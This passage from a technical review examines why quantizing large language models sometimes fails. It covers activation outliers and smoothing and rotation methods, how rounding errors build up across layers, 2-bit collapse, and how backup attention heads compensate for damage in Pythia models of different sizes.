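| Format, with weight decay 0.01 | bf16, fp16 | +0.77%, −1.73% |

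Before rounding, all the models were about equally good except the one with the highest dropout. The team then combined the best settings (weight decay of 0.1, clipping, no dropout and bf16) and trained models of 410M, 6B, 13B and 52B parameters for longer. The failure did not appear at any size. In different places, the paper gives the average change for the 52B model as a loss of 0.24%, a loss of 0.26% and a gain of 0.08%. All three are tiny, whereas OPT-66B, the closest OPT model in size, lost 42%.

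A model of more than 50 billion parameters can therefore avoid the problem, so size alone doesn't cause it. The experiments don't show what went wrong in OPT, though. The worst combination of settings at 6B reduced performance by only 1.7%, and the team trained only the best combination at 13B and 52B. They also couldn't confirm that outlier dimensions were responsible, because the threshold of 6 was too high to identify any in their models and adjusted counts didn't clearly track the damage. A more direct measure, the rounding error in the activations, was consistent with the damage. In one layer they examined, this error was 6.9 times larger for fp16 training than for bf16, and 27.7 times larger for an OPT model of similar size than for their own.

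Model size still seems to matter in combination with the training settings. Ahmadian and colleagues began their experiments at 410M parameters but found so little damage that they moved up to 6B. Read together, the two studies most plausibly suggest that poor settings are harmless in small models and become harmful as models grow. A full test would train models with good and bad settings at several sizes, including one well above 6B.

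The short training is another limitation. At the stated batch size, 200,000 training steps cover about 105 billion tokens, or roughly two per parameter for the 52B model. Quantization damage grew during training in the 6B runs, so a heavily trained 52B model might lose more quality when quantized. But short training can't explain the contrast with OPT-66B, which was trained on only about 4.5 tokens per parameter.

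The training settings may also affect how well weights tolerate rounding. When Ahmadian and colleagues rounded only the weights of their 52B model to 4 bits, its score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, fell by 8.6%. With the same simple method, the score fell by 18.7% for BLOOM-7B and 29.5% for BLOOM-176B. The larger BLOOM model lost more, although larger models usually lose less when only their weights are rounded.

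### Shrinking outliers before rounding

SmoothQuant, also from 2022, avoids the second multiplication by making the outliers smaller. Like AWQ, it divides each activation dimension by a factor and multiplies the matching weights by it:

factor for dimension j = (largest activation in j)^α / (largest weight in j)^(1−α)

In the example above, a factor of 10 for the outlier dimension would reduce the activation from 60 to 6 and raise its weight from 0.01 to 0.10. The other three activations then round as in the middle row of the grid table, and the output is 1.545 instead of 1.31. The larger weights in that dimension can make the weights harder to round. The smoothing strength α sets how much of the rounding difficulty moves from the activations to the weights. As Kurtić and colleagues explain, outliers stay in the same dimensions from one text to the next, so SmoothQuant can calculate its factors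 in advance from calibration data. SmoothQuant is still in use. Red Hat's *Understanding W8A8 INT8 LLM quantization* (2026) combines it with GPTQ to compress Llama 3.1 8B.

Rotation methods such as QuaRot and SpinQuant spread an outlier over all dimensions instead. They multiply the activations x by a rotation matrix Q and the weights W by its transpose, so the two cancel out:

(xQ)(QᵀW) = xW

One common rotation adds and subtracts all the values in different combinations and divides each result by the square root of the number of values. It turns 0.20, −0.70, 1.00 and 60 into 30.25, −29.05, −30.75 and 29.95, which only halves the largest value. With 4,096 dimensions, the divisor is 64, so an outlier of 60 adds or subtracts less than 1 in each dimension. No dimension then stands out, and the rotation works without locating the outliers beforehand.

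These techniques matter most for 4-bit activations, where even moderate outliers reduce accuracy. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) compared methods on models trained to reason at length and found that FlatQuant, which learns a more general transformation than a rotation, was the best for rounding weights and activations together. Kurtić and colleagues did not test 4-bit activations because the available methods still lost accuracy and the main software for running models supported them poorly.

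### SmoothQuant at 405 billion parameters

Lee and colleagues reported what looks like a second case of quantization failing above a certain model size. On the harder of their two leaderboards, 8-bit SmoothQuant lowered Llama 3.1's score by about half a point at 8B and 70B, but by 12 points at 405B. They suggested that SmoothQuant was designed for the activation ranges of models up to OPT-175B and doesn't account for something that matters at 405B.

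Kurtić and colleagues also rounded the weights and activations of the 405B model to 8-bit integers, and its score on the same leaderboard fell by less than a point. The table shows both sets of scores before and after rounding.

| Test | Lee and colleagues | Kurtić and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge, ten options) | 60.0 → 18.2 | 59.7 → 58.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 66.8 → 54.5 | 67.0 → 66.7 |
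| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.3 → 16.7 | 19.5 → 20.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 76.2 → 70.3 | 87.7 → 86.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 37.1 → 35.0 | 38.9 → 35.8 |
| MuSR (long puzzles) | 19.9 → 18.6 | 19.5 → 19.2 |

The most important difference in set-up is that Kurtić and colleagues used SmoothQuant only at 70B. At 405B, giving each token its own activation scale and rounding the weights with GPTQ was enough. Their result therefore doesn't show that SmoothQuant works at 405B, but it does count against Lee and colleagues' explanation. If the 405B model's activations were too extreme for 8-bit integers, rounding them without smoothing should have done serious damage.

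The pattern of losses also suggests a fault in one compressed copy or its test run. MMLU-Pro accounts for more than half of the average drop, while the competition mathematics score fell by only two points, less than in Kurtić and colleagues' tests. Broad damage to the activations should have affected long calculations too. The AWQ copy's collapse on IFEval was just as isolated. Doubts about Lee and colleagues' 16-bit scores at this size matter little here, because their three other compressed copies all scored about 59 on MMLU-Pro.

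The smoothing might still have caused the drop. The default recipe used a smoothing strength of 0.8, which moves most of the quantization difficulty from the activations to the weights, and it listed the GPTQ step twice. Neither choice visibly harmed the 8B or 70B model. Running the 405B model on the same software with weaker or no smoothing would settle whether smoothing was the cause.

In Llama 3.1, the middle-sized model needed special handling of its activations, but the largest did not. Developers therefore can't assume that outliers cause steadily more trouble as the models in a family get larger.

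### Outliers in recent models

Recent research has focused on massive activations, which are rarer and more extreme than the outliers in *LLM.int8()*. A model typically has fewer than ten at a time, according to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026). They sit at a single token position, often the start of the text, and barely change from one input to the next. If the whole text shares one scale, a massive activation makes the grid too coarse for every token. If each token has its own scale, a massive activation affects only its own token, while outliers that recur in most tokens still affect most of the text.

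Massive activations seem to let an attention head do almost nothing when none of the tokens it reads is useful. The head must distribute weights that add up to one over those tokens, and a massive activation makes one token attract nearly all of that weight. Small models develop massive activations too. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) trained models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel for their output, and massive activations formed again inside that channel.

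*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest activation in each of 27 versions of recent public models, measured using about 19.5 million tokens of text. Of the 24 versions in the main set, 20 had massive activations, defined as values above 100 that are also more than 1,000 times the median for the same token. The table shows the largest activations in three model families.

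| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7,968 (1.5B) | 13,248 (7B) | 30,848 (32B) |
| Qwen3.5 | 122 (0.8B) | 956 (9B) | about 1,850 (27B) |
| Gemma 3 | at least 245,760 (4B) | | 696,320 (27B) |

Peak activation values usually rise with model size within a family, though Gemma 2 9B had a lower peak than the 2B model. The differences between families are much larger. Gemma 3 27B's peak was nearly 400 times as high as Qwen3.5 27B's, while the largest Qwen2.5 model's peak was only four times as high as the smallest's. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured a peak of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in the much larger Llama 3 8B.

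Longer training also raised the peak, but only modestly. In Ling-mini, another public model, it grew by 34% between 5 and 20 trillion training tokens. None of these comparisons isolates a cause, because the model families differ in architecture, data and training settings.

A high peak is also only a rough guide to quantization damage. Chen and colleagues found that models with higher peaks generally had larger errors when a whole set of activations shared one 8-bit scale. But nearly all the peaks occur in the values passed between layers, and most models rescale those values before multiplying them by weights. Rounding error depends on how far an outlier exceeds the other values that share its scale, not on its absolute size.

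Developers can train models without the usual outliers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that avoided them over 1 trillion training tokens because its developers replaced Adam, the standard method for updating weights. That is about 700 tokens per parameter, far more than Cohere's 52B model had. According to the same paper, weight decay drives the growth of massive activations, but Ahmadian and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made models easier to quantize. The two studies measured different things and may both be right, but it is not yet settled whether weight decay is a remedy.

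The largest model Chen and colleagues measured had 35 billion parameters, so their survey doesn't show how large peak activations get in today's biggest models. Developers still plan for outliers at that scale. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) notes that the 8-bit training method for one 671-billion-parameter model gave each small block of values its own scale to limit the effect of outliers.

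## How rounding errors build up through the layers

Outliers affect the size of a rounding error, but the harm it does also depends on how strongly the loss responds to it and whether later layers enlarge or shrink it. Measurements inside models suggest that larger models have an advantage in both respects when only the weights are rounded, but that this advantage disappears at about 2 bits.

### The curvature of the loss

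Call the model's weights w and the changes that rounding makes to them δ. If the changes are small, a standard approximation is:

loss increase ≈ gᵀδ + ½ · δᵀHδ

The slope g measures how quickly the loss changes as each weight starts to move. Training pushes these slopes towards zero, so for a fully trained model only the term ½ · δᵀHδ remains. The curvature H is a table with a row and a column for every weight. Its diagonal entries measure how sharply the loss rises when one weight moves alone, and the others describe how errors in two weights combine.

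Suppose two weights have nearly the same effect on the model's output, and their Hessian has diagonal entries of 10 and off-diagonal entries of 8. If rounding raises both weights by 0.04, the loss increases by ½ × (10 + 10 + 2 × 8) × 0.04² = 0.029 nats. If it raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, the 2 × 8 term becomes negative and the loss increases by only 0.003 nats. GPTQ uses the same effect when it adjusts weights within each layer.

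Both δ and H can change with model size. A larger model has more weights and so more errors. If the errors are independent and have a typical size σ, the expected loss increase is ½σ² times the sum of H's diagonal entries. With errors of the same size, a model with ten times as many weights has a smaller expected loss increase only if its average curvature per weight is less than a tenth as high. That is plausible because each weight contributes a smaller share of the output, but it needs measuring. For an 8-billion-parameter model, H would have 6.4 × 10^19 entries, so researchers test how the loss changes in selected directions instead of computing all of H.

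### Predicting quality from the shape of the loss

Xu, Lan and colleagues ran such tests on 18 public models from five families, the largest with 13B parameters (*Scaling laws for post-training quantized large language models*, 2024). They moved all of a model's weights in a random direction, a little further each time, and recorded the loss. They expressed the distance in decibels, as 20 · log₁₀(length of w / length of δ). At 40 dB the change δ is a hundredth as long as the weights w, and at 20 dB it is a tenth.

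In every model, the loss stayed almost flat at first, then rose steeply and finally levelled off. Within a family, the loss was usually flatter near the trained weights in larger models, although OPT was an exception on one measure. The size of the rounding errors doesn't explain this advantage, because the error relative to the weights was about the same at every model size in the block-scaled formats that Xu and colleagues mainly used. As with the benchmark results, part of the advantage may come from larger models being trained on fewer tokens per parameter.

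The steep part of the curve also limits the second-order formula, which typically failed below 20 dB. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4-bit rounding of Qwen3 32B produced an error about 9.5% as long as the weights, which is just over 20 dB and so close to that limit. Removing one bit roughly doubles the error, which subtracts about 6 dB, so 3-bit rounding is at about 14 dB, where the formula is unreliable.

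The same curve explains why GPTQ helps much more at some bit-widths than at others. On OPT-1.3B, it greatly improved a 3-bit format but made little difference at 6, 4 or 2 bits. Xu and colleagues found that rounding errors usually point in flatter directions than random changes do, and that GPTQ finds even flatter ones. This advantage matters most where plain rounding has reached the steep part of the curve but GPTQ has not. At higher precision both are on the flat part, and at 2 bits both are past the rise.

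Xu and colleagues then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict a language model's loss after GPTQ. The inputs included the model's size, its original loss, details of the number format and the local slope of the loss. The predictions were reasonably accurate for Pythia 1B and MPT 7B, two models from families absent from the training data. The most important input was the same model's loss after plain rounding, so using the method requires quantizing and testing the target model first. It therefore can't replace a test on a very large model. The method was also less suited to ordinary integer formats, whose errors varied more from model to model.

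### Random changes and real rounding

Other experiments find that larger models tolerate random changes better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5 models and scored their answers as right or wrong. The range of noise that left the scores unchanged grew between the 0.5B and 32B models. When the researchers searched for the most harmful direction, even a small step in that direction destroyed every ability they tested. The scores stayed unchanged over a range of noise partly because answers were marked only right or wrong, since measures based on probabilities changed smoothly.

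One kind of flatness comes from how researchers set up the test. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) points out that if the total length of the change is fixed, a wider network spreads it over more weights, so each weight moves less. Xu and colleagues mostly avoid this by fixing the length of the change relative to the weights. In three of their five model families, the typical weight was about the same size in small and large models, so each weight moved by a similar amount.

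Random noise can still be a poor substitute for rounding, especially of activations. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) tested how well models continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Models kept 0.1% of their accuracy with 3-bit activations, but 68.1% with random noise of the same size. Randomly changing the signs of the rounding errors, but not their sizes, gave the same result as the noise, so most of the harm in that experiment came from the direction of the errors. So results on noise tolerance can't show by themselves that a larger model will tolerate rounded activations.

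### Adding up the layers

The second-order formula becomes easier to use if each layer's errors add to the damage separately. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, proved that this is approximately true under certain conditions:

perplexity after rounding ≈ original perplexity + Σ αₗ · tₗ²

Here tₗ is the length of the rounding error in layer l divided by the length of that layer's weights. The constant αₗ measures how sensitive the model is to errors in that layer and doesn't depend on the quantization method. The proof assumes that the errors are small, that the trained weights are at a minimum of the loss, that the loss curves about equally in all directions within a layer, and that there is no interaction between layers. On Llama 3.1 8B, the formula predicted perplexity well from 8 bits down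 to about 3 but not at 2.

Malinovskii and colleagues rotate the weights before rounding, which gives them nearly the same bell-shaped distribution in any model. The relative error tₗ then depends only on the rounding grid. If a small and a large model are rounded this way on the same grid, their relative errors are the same, so any difference in damage must come from the constants αₗ and the number of layers.

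The theorem doesn't cover methods like GPTQ, which minimize the error in a layer's output instead of its weights. As *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) explains, the two errors match only when activations are equally strong in all directions, and outliers make some directions much stronger than others. The theorem also doesn't explain why one layer or model is more sensitive than another. An error in an early layer passes through all the later ones, so the early layer's constant includes their effect on the error.

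### Signal and noise in Qwen3

Zhou and colleagues also looked for the cause of the Qwen3 models' benchmark losses by feeding the same text to the original and quantized copies of each model and comparing their internal values. The original values are the signal, and the differences that rounding causes are the noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 10 · log₁₀(signal energy / noise energy), where energy is the sum of the squared values.

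For an error that has just entered the model, the ratio splits exactly into three parts:

SNR = M + S − N

M = 10 · log₁₀(‖w‖² / ‖δ‖²)

S = 10 · log₁₀(wᵀΣw / ‖w‖²)

N = 10 · log₁₀(δᵀΣδ / ‖δ‖²)

Here w is the set of weights that produces one output, and ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares. Σ is the matrix of average products of pairs of inputs, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1. M is high when the rounding error is small compared with the weights. S is high when the activations line up with the weights and produce a strong output, and N is high when they line up with the error.

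At 4 bits, the weights 0.12, −0.80, 0.33 and 0.46 from the first rounding example have errors of −0.02, 0, −0.03 and 0.04. The table shows the effect of these errors with two different sets of activations, in whole decibels.

| Activations | Exact output | Error in output | M | S | N | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1.71 | −0.01 | 25 | −1 | −21 | 45 |
| −1, −1, −1, 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 25 | −8 | −2 | 19 |

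Both rows use the same rounded weights. The errors almost cancel with the upper set of activations but all add up with the lower set, which also produces a weaker output. Zhou and colleagues calculated the three parts over many tokens and took medians over channels, layers and weight matrices. The next table shows how the parts changed.

| Change | M | S | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits | falls | unchanged | changes slightly |
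| Different quantization method | changes | unchanged | changes |
| Different task | unchanged | changes | changes |
| Larger Qwen3 model, 0.6B to 14B | rises up to the middle sizes, then falls slightly | tends to fall | tends to fall |

School mathematics problems had the lowest SNR of the three types of text tested, mainly because their activations aligned most closely with the rounding errors. That fits the heavier losses on reasoning benchmarks at 3 bits. AWQ had small weight errors, but a high N cancelled part of that benefit.

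Model size affects all three parts. In larger Qwen3 models, the activations line up less with the rounding errors, which raises the SNR, but they also line up less with the weights, which lowers it. Together, the three parts give larger models a higher SNR, though not at every step up in size, and no single part accounts for the advantage.

Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of quantized models to check whether SNR reflects real damage. When the models differed only in bit-width, the one with the higher SNR also kept more of its benchmark score in 98.3% of pairs. When they differed only in size, the same was true in 88 to 89% of pairs with SNR computed from typical channels. With SNR computed from the pooled energy of all channels and layers, the share fell to 47.7%, no better than guessing, because a few channels with very large values can dominate the total.

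### How later layers change an inherited error

Zhou and colleagues next followed the errors from block to block (a block is one complete layer, with its attention and feed-forward parts). They used the noise-to-signal ratio R, which is noise energy divided by signal energy, so a higher value means more damage. Their simplified formula is:

R(l+1) ≈ G(l) · R(l) + Q(l)

R(l) is the error entering block l. Q(l) is the new error from rounding that block's own weights, which the researchers measured by feeding the original model's values into the quantized block. The block amplifies the incoming error if its gain, G(l), is above 1 and dampens it if G(l) is below 1. They measured the gain by feeding the quantized model's values into the original block.

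Suppose the first block's input has no error and every block adds a new error of 0.01. The table compares two models that differ only in their gain.

| Blocks passed | R with a gain of 1.1 | R with a gain of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.061 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.159 | 0.080 |

After ten blocks, the model that amplifies errors has twice as much noise, although both models rounded their weights equally well. The first block's error has grown to 0.024 in that model and shrunk to 0.006 in the other. Larger models usually have more blocks, so the gain matters more in them. With a gain of 0.95, R can never exceed 0.01 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.20, however deep the model is. With a gain of 1.1, R would pass 40 after 64 blocks, and the noise would far exceed the signal.

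In Qwen3 models with 3-bit GPTQ weights, error inherited from earlier layers made up most of the total at every depth. The 0.6B and 1.7B models kept amplifying it through their middle layers. The larger models mostly passed it on unchanged or dampened it slightly, except in a few isolated layers that amplified it strongly. They also added less new error in most layers. Both differences help explain why the larger models kept more of their benchmark scores at 3 bits.

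The simplified formula leaves out the interaction between new and inherited errors, which can raise or lower the total. On a logarithmic scale, it still accounted for 98% of the variation in accumulated error on commonsense text and 92% on mathematics problems, which confirms that the interaction is usually small. The researchers measured the gains and new errors on the same models they used to test the formula, so these results don't show that it can predict the error in an untested model.

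The evidence on gains is narrower than the benchmark evidence. It covers one model family up to 14B parameters, one method and one bit-width, with only the weights rounded. Even within that family, a larger model doesn't always have a lower gain than the next smaller one. The gains are calculated from energy pooled within each layer, so they have the same weakness as the pooled SNR, which failed to rank models of different sizes. The researchers' figures for typical channels show less accumulated error in larger models, but they don't measure the gain itself. The researchers compared existing models without changing their gains, so the link between lower gain and better scores is a correlation.

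### Why trained models dampen errors

*Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* reports experiments that go beyond correlation by changing how errors combine inside a model. Each block adds an update to the values it receives, so the error after a block is the inherited error plus the error in the update. If these two errors point in opposite directions, they partly cancel. Chen, Beyer and colleagues rounded Qwen3 32B to 4 bits without calibration and found that this cancellation offset about half of the error energy that the updates added over the first 48 blocks.

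An untrained copy with random weights had almost no cancellation. Its weights had nearly the same relative rounding error as the trained model's, but the final error in its internal values was 5.5 times as large. The tendency to cancel errors therefore develops during training. The cancellation came almost entirely from how each block responded to error from earlier blocks, not from the block's own rounded weights, so it is the kind of effect that Zhou and colleagues' gain is meant to capture.

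To test whether cancellation matters, the team removed it from blocks 17 to 48 while keeping each update's error the same size. The final relative error almost tripled. When they reversed the direction of the errors that would have cancelled, the final error rose more than eightfold. These figures are averages that exclude about 0.3% of token positions, where the error grew so large that it would have dominated the result. The main experiments used a single 32B model, so they do more to explain why trained models withstand rounding than to explain why larger models do.

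The model's last step further reduces the effect of the remaining error. To score each possible next token, the model compares its final list of values with a stored list for that token. Rounding turned the final list by an average of 12.5 degrees, but its angle to a typical token's list changed by only 0.16 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most of a turn doesn't affect the angle to any particular list. According to the team's formula, this reduction grows with the square root of the model's width. Wider models may therefore benefit more, unless their token scores also depend on finer differences in angle.

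### Why size stops helping at 2 bits

The ten-block example shows one way the advantages of size could disappear at 2 bits, where all five Qwen3 models scored close to chance. Each bit removed roughly quadruples the error energy, so a new error of 0.01 per block at 4 bits becomes about 0.16 at 2 bits. After ten blocks, R would be about 2.6 with a gain of 1.1 and 1.3 with a gain of 0.95. The lower gain still halves R, but R is above 1 in both models, which means the noise is stronger than the signal.

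In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined what breaks inside compressed models. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to complete factual statements such as "The capital of [country] is", and checked their results on three other models with 7B to 9B parameters. When the 4-bit model answered wrongly, the right answer was usually still among its top five predictions. In the 2-bit model, the right answer ranked in the thousands, and the model produced common words and punctuation instead.

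The two failures differ sharply in the feed-forward part of each layer, where the sign of a gate largely decides whether a unit is active. At 2 bits, more than 30% of the gates changed sign, so the model activated mostly the wrong units and the feed-forward output bore almost no resemblance to the original. At 4 bits, the output still had a similarity of about 0.8 to the original, where 1 means the same direction, even on questions the model got wrong.

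At 2 bits, the errors also lay mostly along the directions that carry the model's main signal, with an overlap of about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 4 bits, the overlap was about 0.3, closer to that of random noise. The second-order formula assumes small errors around a working model, so it is of little use once rounding has changed which units are active.

Very few 2-bit layers are enough to cause the failure. The team rounded only the first layers of Llama 3.1 8B to 2 bits, kept the rest at 16 bits, and tested it on questions that the 4-bit model had answered correctly.

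| Layers at 2 bits | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| First layer | 65.5% |
| First two | 41.7% |
| First four | 10.7% |
| First six | 2.5% |

When two layers were rounded, the other 30 couldn't recover the lost information. In the reverse test, where the first layers were precise and the later ones had 2-bit weights, the internal values stayed close to the original only until they reached the 2-bit layers.

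The 4-bit failures were much easier to repair than the 2-bit ones. In Llama and Mistral, keeping the first two layers at 8 bits restored about two-thirds of the answers that 4-bit rounding had made wrong. Strengthening the model's most confident internal prediction raised this to 75% for Llama and 81% for Mistral. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because the test included only questions the 4-bit model had failed, so no change could lower its score. Similar measures did not repair the 2-bit models, and neither did adding a small set of correcting weights. The team concluded that such models need retraining.

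The 4-bit tests also suggest that the Qwen3 gains may not apply to other families. In Llama and Mistral, most of the damage came from the first few layers, while in Qwen3 and Gemma 2 it built up evenly through the model. A larger Llama model might therefore benefit more from precise early layers than from low gains in the middle layers.

Collapse depends on the size and direction of the rounding errors, not just on the number of bits. Malinovskii and colleagues note that more complex methods, which round several weights together or use specially designed grids, can be competitive even at 2 bits. With those methods, a larger model could have an advantage at a bit-width where GPTQ makes models of every size unusable.

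## How well the rest of the network compensates for damage

When compression damages one part of a model, other parts can make up for some of the loss. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta and colleagues compared models at equal internal damage and found that this compensation mostly weakens as models grow. They make the most direct case that compression hurts larger models more.

### Copying a name from earlier in the sentence

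The test sentences look like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores to probabilities. Gupta and colleagues subtracted the repeated name's logit from the right name's. A difference of m means the model gives the right name e^m times the probability of the wrong one. The intact models' average differences ranged from 3.95 to 5.05, which makes the right name roughly 50 to 160 times as probable. These models gave the right name the higher logit on at least 99% of the prompts.

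*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, performs this task. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others steer later heads away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name. Gupta and colleagues call the copying heads retrieval heads, a term from *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024). According to *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), researchers usually find retrieval heads by hiding a short fact in a long, irrelevant text and counting how often each head attends most strongly to the token the model is about to write. Gupta and colleagues adapted this count to the name sentences.

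Another group of heads suppresses copying. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one such head in GPT-2 small. When earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, this head attends back to that token and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. This behaviour accounts for at least 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text. In the name task, the token that earlier layers predict is the right answer, so suppressing it makes the prediction slightly worse.

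### Self-repair

Removing important attention heads often does less damage than their contribution would suggest. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main name movers in GPT-2 small changes the logit difference by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

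This self-repair also occurs in larger models. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model and found that a later attention layer often contributed more. The model had not been trained with parts randomly switched off, so such training can't explain the compensation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair on ordinary text after disabling single attention heads in several model families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes restoring more than the disabled head had contributed.

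One of several mechanisms that compensate for damage is the final normalization, which rescales the model's last list of values to a standard overall size. Removing an attention head usually reduces the overall size of these values, so the rescaling enlarges what remains, including other heads' support for the right token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores around 30% of a removed head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure only a rough guide.

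Copy suppression is another way the network compensates for damage. Suppose a retrieval head adds 1.0 to the right name's logit and a later head responds by subtracting 0.7. If the retrieval head is removed, the later head no longer subtracts its 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. McDougall and colleagues found that this loss of suppression accounted for 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2 small on the name task. Backup heads, by contrast, normally attend less to a name that the name mover heads have already copied, so they attend more to it when those heads are removed.

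Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that none of this requires the network to react to damage. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. Instead of deleting the main signal for the verdict, they weakened it in steps and then reversed it. The contribution of most later units followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

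Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. A unit with an own value of 0.1 and a slope γ of −0.3 contributes −0.2 in the intact model and +0.1 without the signal, though its slope stays the same. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those had slopes that opposed the signal. If this account is right, a model's capacity for repair is largely built into its weights before compression. Ahmad and colleagues tested only one size per family, so their results don't show how that capacity changes with size.

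### Accounting for the lost support

Gupta and colleagues split the effect of damage into five quantities, all in logits:

- D, the deficit, is the direct support for the right name that the damaged heads no longer provide.
- R, the release, is the reduction in copy suppression.
- B, the backup response, is the net change in direct support from all other heads and feed-forward layers.
- N is the effect of the final normalization.
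- H, the harm, is the fall in the logit difference at the output.

They are related by:

H = D − R − B − N

The researchers rounded the weights of Pythia-410M's ten most important retrieval heads to 4 bits. The heads' direct support for the right name fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54, so the rest of the network made up 1.16 logits, or 68% of the loss. Without this compensation, the odds of the right name would have shrunk by a factor of 5.5 instead of 1.7.

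The researchers made the rounding in this example deliberately bad by stretching the grid to three times the necessary range on one side. This roughly doubles the step between grid points if the largest positive and negative weights are similar in size. The example shows that a small change at the output can hide a much larger loss inside the network, but it doesn't show how much damage a normal 4-bit quantizer does.

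After the ten top retrieval heads in another model, GPT-2 XL, were switched off completely, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. The backup response supplied 0.51 of this and the release of suppression 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization.

### Repair at different sizes

Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same text in the same order. They switched off retrieval heads in order of importance and estimated the effect when each model had lost 0.5 logits of direct support. The 410M model compensated for the entire loss and ended 0.05 logits above its original score. The 12B model compensated for only about 0.12 logits, leaving a loss of about 0.38 logits at the output.

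A second experiment used 2,000 new prompts and a larger deficit of about 0.8 logits. The last column of the table is H divided by D. A negative share means the score ended above its original value.

| Model | Deficit (D) | Release (R) | Backup (B) | Normalization (N) | Harm (H) | Share reaching the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −8% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | −28% |
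| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −4% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 54% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 68% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 68% |

The rest of the network compensated for all of the damage in the three smallest models, but at 2.8B parameters more than half of the deficit reached the output. That share was the same at 6.9B and 12B, so these results give little reason to expect it to keep rising in larger models.

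Copy suppression explains only part of the pattern. The release of copy suppression accounted for most of the repair at 410M but almost none at 1B and 1.4B, where backup components accounted for nearly all of it. Repair dropped sharply between 1.4B and 2.8B because the backup response fell from 0.75 to 0.18 logits.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models rely more on suppression because they overshoot. In the four smaller models, the right name's lead over the wrong name, computed from the values after each layer, peaked partway through and then fell. In the two largest, it kept growing until the last layer. The undamaged 410M model had about 1.1 logits of suppression that could be released, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model. In saved copies from four of the training runs, overshoot and suppression tended to develop together, but that doesn't prove one causes the other. The overshoot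 also disappeared when the researchers compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name.

Another study of Pythia casts some doubt on the role of suppression. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that copy-suppression heads helped Pythia models choose the right name by lowering the wrong name's score more than the right one's. If so, less suppression would add to the damage instead of repairing it. The two studies may disagree because the teams selected the heads differently. For their comparison, Gupta and colleagues used the two highest-scoring heads at every size, even though only one passed their stricter test at 410M.

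Backup heads still protect the answer in larger models, even though the overall backup response is weak. When Gupta and colleagues held the main responding heads at their original output, harm rose by 0.30 logits in the 12B model, although the net response of all the remaining heads was only 0.07. In the 2.8B model, harm rose by 0.84. Some heads therefore protect the answer while other components probably make it worse, and the two effects largely cancel. Covering 90% of the positive response took one head at 1B and 34 at 12B. Tigges and colleagues also found that larger Pythia models use more components for the same task, though the basic procedure stays similar.

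Blocking both the backup heads and the suppression heads from responding raised the 2.8B model's harm to 1.77 logits, twice its deficit (D). D counts only the retrieval heads' direct effect on the output, but later components may also need the information those heads supply. Larger models could therefore pass on more of the deficit because removing the heads does more indirect damage, not only because their backups are weaker.

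### Rounding and pruning the heads

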